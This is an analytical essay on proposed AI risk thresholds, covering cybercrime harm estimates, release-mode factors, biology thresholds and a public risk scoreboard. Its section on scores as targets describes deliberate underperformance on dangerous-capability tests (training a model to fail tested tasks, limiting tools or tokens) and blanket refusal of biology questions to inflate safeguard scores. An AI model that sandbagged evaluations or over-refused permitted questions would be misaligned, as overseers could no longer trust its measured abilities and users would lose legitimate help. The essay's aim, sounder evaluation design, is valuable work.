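Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that would apply to every company and that outsiders could check. Their main example compares two models released in April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Both sometimes completed The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under that policy.

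To estimate the harm at stake, Anterola and colleagues start with global cybercrime costs of $500 billion a year, a figure with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, ranging from simple phishing to sabotage by states. For each type:

*added harm = extra attempts × their chance of success × damage per success*

For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10 per cent more with it. If 60 per cent of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each success causes $4 million of damage, AI adds $12 billion of damage a year. The 60 per cent is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, a simulation they chose as their main indicator because it covers a whole intrusion and models had not saturated it. They rejected Cybench because models had saturated it, and kept BountyBench as a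 secondary indicator.

They then multiply the added harm by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. Publishing the weights doubles the harm compared with public access, because users can remove the safeguards. Restricting the model to vetted users cuts the harm to 0.1 per cent for the least skilled attackers but only to 9 per cent for the most skilled, who are better at posing as legitimate customers. The table gives the total for a model like Mythos Preview at three estimates of global cybercrime.

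| Release | Cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

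Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law, SB 53. At the central estimate, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the level under public access to stay below that figure. Limiting access to vetted users appears to achieve this, but the release factors are the researchers' guesses. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assume, the central estimate for vetted access would also exceed $1 billion.

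The factors matter because companies release the same model in different ways. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Under the table's factors, a filtered public model would cause over 100 times as much harm as the same model restricted to vetted users. But the table assumes that filters prevent only about two-fifths of the harm, and Fable's filters could prevent much more.

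### How far the estimate moves

The next table shows how other assumptions affect the central estimate for public access. The last two rows follow from the paper's figures but do not appear in the paper.

| Assumption | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Defenders' use of AI cancels 75% of the added harm from simpler attacks | $30.7 billion |
| The model completes two of ten simulated attacks | $55.9 billion |
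| The model completes none | $49.9 billion |
| Intrusions into large companies succeed 8.4% of the time | $52.4 billion |
| Existing attackers also get the higher success rates | About $164 billion |

The 8.4 per cent is the paper's alternative estimate, calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step. It is about a seventh of the simulation result, and the paper does not resolve the difference. The final row reflects a larger omission. Anterola and colleagues count the harm from extra attacks but assume that AI does not help attacks that would have happened anyway. For ransomware against large companies, the success rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If the higher rate also applied to the original 50,000 attempts, the added harm would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

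With public access, the estimated harm exceeds the $1 billion limit in every row, even for a model that never completes the simulation. Most of this harm comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, whose estimates do not depend on the indicator. A regulator who applied the limit strictly would therefore have restricted much weaker models. The limit is also only 0.2 per cent of the estimated global cost of cybercrime, and SB 53 applies its figure to a single incident, whereas these estimates cover a year of mostly small ones.

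Anterola and colleagues would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones at all, using up to 100 million tokens. They base this threshold on the change from models that never finished to models that sometimes did, rather than on these totals, and they state that it would stand even if the harm figures changed. It is therefore a capability threshold, and the risk estimate explains why it matters.

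They also want to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because with their method the lower end is above zero if a model succeeds even once. A model with a true success rate of 5 per cent would cross the threshold in about 40 per cent of ten-run tests. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5 per cent would be stricter, because a model would need at least three successes in ten runs.

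GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview have crossed this threshold, and the newer models that solved Zero Energy presumably would too. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose higher levels for finding flaws independently and for breaking into well-defended networks. They think AI has already reached the first level for open-source software, where one system found 203 previously unknown flaws.

### Why biology has no numerical threshold

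For biology, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula with casualties instead of dollars, but they don't fill in the numbers. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Existing tests concentrate on planning and laboratory knowledge, and no single test is unsaturated, widely accepted and relevant to the whole attack. Sophisticated biological attacks are also so rare that nobody can check estimates against past cases.

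They describe the threshold they would set if they had the data. It would apply if the 90th percentile of the estimated uplift in attackers' overall success exceeded a set level. If that level were two, a one-in-ten chance that AI at least doubled the success rate would meet this condition. The uplift would also have to come from stages where physical obstacles or a lack of practical skill now stop most attackers. High scores on written tests would not trigger the threshold by themselves, which is consistent with the laboratory trial in which AI made no significant difference to novices' success.

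With this rule, greater uncertainty about a large uplift would make a model more likely to cross the threshold. That is sensible for a precautionary limit, and it would give companies a reason to pay for better trials.

### Acting on capability alone

Capability thresholds are quick to check. Testers can run a simulated attack many times within days, whereas the human experts in the ransomware study needed about eight weeks to estimate the parameters of one scenario. An outside body can also repeat a test under the same conditions. It would be much harder to audit an estimate of added harm that varies from $14 billion to $136 billion depending on the cost of global cybercrime.

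Capability limits can also work where nobody knows how to model the harm. Waiting for a convincing estimate of that harm could mean acting too late. For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the pace of progress, set at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

A capability threshold applies equally to a model that anyone can download and one that only vetted hospitals can use. It also does not account for whether criminals could switch to an equally good free model. Once every new model has crossed the threshold, it cannot be used to single out the most dangerous ones.

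A test result should probably trigger a minimum set of safeguards automatically, and a risk model should be used to decide what else is necessary. To relax the safeguards, a company would have to use audited data on how well they work to show that the risk would stay within a stated tolerance. Uncertainty about the harm would then delay relaxing the safeguards rather than introducing them.

### When a score becomes a target

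Once permission to sell a model depends on a test score, the company has a reason to influence the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target. Companies want high scores on ordinary leaderboards, but a company that wants to avoid restrictions benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It could get a low score without falsifying results, by giving the model poor tools or too few tokens. It could also train the model to fail at the tested tasks while leaving closely related skills intact.

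Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the token limit and the tools in advance, which makes such tactics harder. Tests with a fixed limit can still understate what a model could do for an attacker who pays for more tokens, since performance in the tests they cite rose by up to 59 per cent between 10 million and 100 million tokens. They also note that a company could delay a release to stay under the limit on the pace of progress.

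Safeguard scores have the same weakness. A company could refuse almost every biology question and get an excellent score for blocking dangerous ones. SecureBio's test would expose this because it also counts how many harmless questions a model answers, but it might not detect a filter tuned to its particular prompts. Secret tasks help with this, and so would outside testers whose job is to get the highest score they can, since their incentive would be the opposite of the company's.

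### Why a public grade is not a risk estimate

Public scoreboards add to the pressure on companies to score well, and readers can easily mistake the scores for measurements of risk. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which grades 18 models from F- to A+ on the EU Code's four risks. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, reworded or placed in simulated situations. For weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic and OpenAI get an A- and Mistral gets an F.

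A high grade means that a company's models mostly responded safely. A strong model that gets an A for refusing nearly every dangerous request could still do more harm with the few it answers than a weak model that gets an F for answering them all, because the weak model's answers may be useless to an attacker.

The index lets readers take general ability into account by choosing a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

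*grade score = (safety score)^(1 − w) × (100 − capability score)^w*

Two invented models show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Safety score | Capability score | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and careful | 80 | 70 | 80 | 49 | 30 |
| Weak and careless | 40 | 20 | 40 | 57 | 80 |

The strong model looks twice as safe if the reader gives capability no weight, but less safe at the middle weight. Emmerson and colleagues let readers see how the weight changes the result, which is better than hiding one fixed weight. However, the data don't show which weight best reflects the expected harm, because the formula has no terms for attackers, attempts or damage. The capability score, like Epoch's index, also measures general ability rather than skill at hacking or making weapons.

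Readers can also choose to count only a model's worst response to each item, which lowers scores by 14 to 37 points. This setting is more relevant to misuse, since an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

Emmerson and colleagues state that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk, but users may not realise this. In a survey of 21 people who had tried it, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent. A plainer name, such as "safe response score", would probably mislead fewer people than "Systemic Risk Index".
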